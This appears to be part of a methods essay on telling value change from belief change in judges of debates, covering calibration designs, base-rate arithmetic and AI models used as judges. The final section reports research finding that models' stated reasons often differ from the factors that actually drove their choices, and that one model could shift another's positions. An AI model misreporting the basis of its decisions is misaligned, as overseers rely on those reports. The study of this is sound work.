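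No persuasion study appears to have published a table like this, though several have come close. *Is it true? (When) does it matter?* describes three studies that independently varied how likely and how desirable an argument's predicted outcomes were. In all three, desirability was more closely related to people's attitudes. Those are the right two variables to manipulate, but the studies aimed to compare their effects, not to test whether an analyst could tell them apart. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) used online exchanges that raters had placed near the ends of a scale from emotional to factual, and measured how far each kind changed people's beliefs. But the ratings describe only the texts, and an emotional text can change a reader's factual beliefs.

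Values-only texts may also be hard to write. In 1975, the consumer researcher Lutz tested two ways of changing attitudes to a brand. He found considerable potential in changing people's beliefs about the brand's attributes, but was less certain that changing the value they placed on those attributes would work. Chakravarti, Edell and colleagues (1978), in *Attitude Change or Attitude Formation?*, questioned whether his experiments had changed attitudes or only formed new ones. Similarly, a judge who had never thought about wood smoke might be forming an attitude rather than changing one.

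The closest model for a calibration study comes from research on reaction times. Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, had 20 students watch clouds of moving dots and press a button to show whether they drifted left or right. The researchers made some trials harder, told the students to favour either speed or accuracy, and made one direction more common in some blocks. They built 14 data sets from the results, each comparing two conditions. The conditions differed in known ways, except in one data set where they did not differ.

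Seventeen teams of specialists, who didn't know what had varied, used the students' speed and accuracy to decide whether the conditions in each data set differed in the ease of the task, the students' caution, their bias toward one answer, or the time they needed for things other than deciding, such as pressing the button. Dutilh and colleagues scored each answer as correct, a miss, a false alarm, or an effect in the wrong direction. The teams used 17 different procedures and were right 71% of the time on average, ranging from 62% to 84%.

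### Whether an argument changed only one thing

Those percentages depend on the answer key. Dutilh and colleagues first assumed that telling students to be accurate only made them more cautious. The instruction may also make students press the button more deliberately, and when the researchers rescored the same answers on that assumption, the top team fell from 84% to 68%, while the average for the five teams that used the simplest version of the most popular model rose from 74% to 83%.

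When the students were trying to be accurate, making one direction more common did not visibly bias their answers. Most teams failed to report bias in the three data sets where this mattered, probably because there was none to find. Similarly, if a text meant to change only values changes no one's values, a good method will look insensitive.

A debate researcher would face both difficulties. Suppose some of the factual texts mention that most of the people killed by smoke are infants, and 20 of the 30 judges counted as false alarms really did come to care more about these deaths. Then only 10 of the remaining 180 judges are false alarms, and the rate is about 6% instead of 15%.

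Writers' intentions are a poor guide to what a text does. Many persuasion experiments have used "strong" and "weak" arguments developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) describes a study in which Areni and Lutz asked people to rate these arguments. The two kinds differed in how desirable the predicted consequences seemed, but not in how likely. A researcher who used the weak arguments to represent doubtful facts would have been testing the effect of less desirable consequences instead.

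Researchers can check the texts by giving placebo questions, like those of Dafoe and colleagues, to a separate group of readers and keeping only the texts that move the intended answers. This check is partly circular because it relies on the kind of items the researcher is trying to validate. If a factual text raises the utilities, the text may have changed people's values, or the value items may be measuring beliefs. Screening the texts with trade-off questions and then testing the ratings makes the check more independent, though both types of question can make a derived value look like a basic one.

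Two versions of a factual text give a cleaner comparison. If two real studies of wood smoke give very different estimates of deaths, the researcher can write the same article twice, changing only the estimate. Both versions draw equal attention to deaths, so if utilities rise equally among readers of each, the increase comes from the subject and not from the number. Telling every reader both estimates at the end ensures that no one leaves with only half the evidence.

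Researchers can also use payments to create a known value change. Judges in a game might earn money for each simulated death they prevent and lose money for each household they burden. Moore and colleagues likewise paid people in one experiment to choose according to assigned values. If the payment per prevented death rises between rounds while the stated probabilities stay the same, the researcher knows exactly what changed. This tests whether the questions and the arithmetic can recover a known change. It can't show how they perform when a person comes to care more about real deaths, so a study needs both kinds of test. For the texts, the study should also report error rates under each plausible answer key, as Dutilh and colleagues did.

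### How many flagged wins are real

Even accurate error rates don't show how far to trust a single classification, because that also depends on how common value change is. Suppose debaters win over 1,000 judges, value change plays a part in 20% of those wins, and the method has the sensitivity of 80% and the false-alarm rate of 15% in the table above:

| | Values changed | Values did not change | Total |
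|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 680 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 160 of the 280 flagged wins, or 57%, involved a real change of values. That share would rise to 84% if value change played a part in half of all wins, and fall to 22% if it played a part in 5%. Punishing every flagged win would therefore often punish a debater that had only informed the judge.

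The share for the whole group is easier to estimate. The researcher subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives (28 − 15) / (80 − 15) = 20%.

This correction works only if the error rates from the calibration texts also hold for debates, and they may not. With the noisy value score described earlier, a cutoff of 16 points gives false alarms in 15% of judges and catches 80% of real changes when those changes are about 29 points. A writer who tries hard might produce calibration texts that shift values that much, but if debates shift them by 10 points, the same cutoff catches only 35% of the changes.

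In that case 190 of the 1,000 wins are flagged, and 70 of those involve a real value change. A researcher who still assumed a sensitivity of 80% would estimate that value change contributed to (19 − 15) / 65 = 6% of wins, when the true figure is 20%. The calibration texts therefore need to include some that are weak enough to move judges only about as far as a real debate does.

### When the judge is a language model

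A researcher can remove order effects by putting each question to a fresh copy of an AI judge that has read the same transcript, and can also ask the same question a hundred times. If single answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the change in the average has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 10-point shift would be visible in a single judge. A hundred copies of one model still count as one judge, so the results are evidence about that model only.

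The "before" copies also need a transcript of about the same length on another subject, because long texts can change a model's answers even when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures. Grok 4 then changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions. A follow-up session has no equivalent for a model that keeps no memory between conversations.

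The harder problem is that a model's stated values may not predict its verdicts. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, on choices between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had a low, medium or high score on each of four attributes, which for policies were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. The researchers fitted a regression to each model's choices and used it to infer which attribute had mattered most each time. The regression predicted about 80% of the model's choices on new pairs.

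When asked to name the most important attribute, the models gave the one inferred by the regression in 61% of cases. Asking a fresh copy to score how decisive each attribute was did no better. Some of the mismatches were near ties, since the named and inferred attributes differed in only 11% of cases in the quarter where one attribute led most clearly. When they differed, the regression was the better guide. In 314 such cases, removing the inferred attribute from the description changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named one.

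It is therefore safer to infer a model judge's weights from the verdicts of fresh copies on many imaginary cities than to ask it for utilities. Several copies should judge each city, because Freedman and Toni's models were also noisy. When the researchers reordered a problem or asked it again, two answers agreed on the choice only 73% of the time. Their experiment involved no persuasion, so it doesn't show whether the inferred weights would reflect the effect of a debate.

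The permitted answers can also change the results, so a researcher should fix the answer format in advance and use it in every round. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete situations. Letting models give a neutral answer to the abstract questions made the two agree much better. But when models could also stay neutral in the concrete situations, many kept answering that it depended or that the options were equal, and the agreement disappeared. *Mind the Gap* also found that showing models their own stated ranking of 16 values didn't reliably make their choices match it, so telling a model judge what to value is a doubtful way to create a known value change for calibration.

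Geng and colleagues had one model try to change another's position on moral dilemmas and safety questions, using either information or appeals to values. Which worked better on GPT-5 depended on the measure. It switched sides more often after information (72.7% of cases, against 60.8% after appeals to values), but appeals to values moved its position further on a scale from 0 to 100 (35.6 points, against 29.4). The researchers recorded positions and actions but not separate probabilities and utilities, so a model may have switched after an appeal to values because it inferred new facts. Calibration texts would show how often that happens, but the error rates would have to come from the same model, since those from human judges may not carry over.
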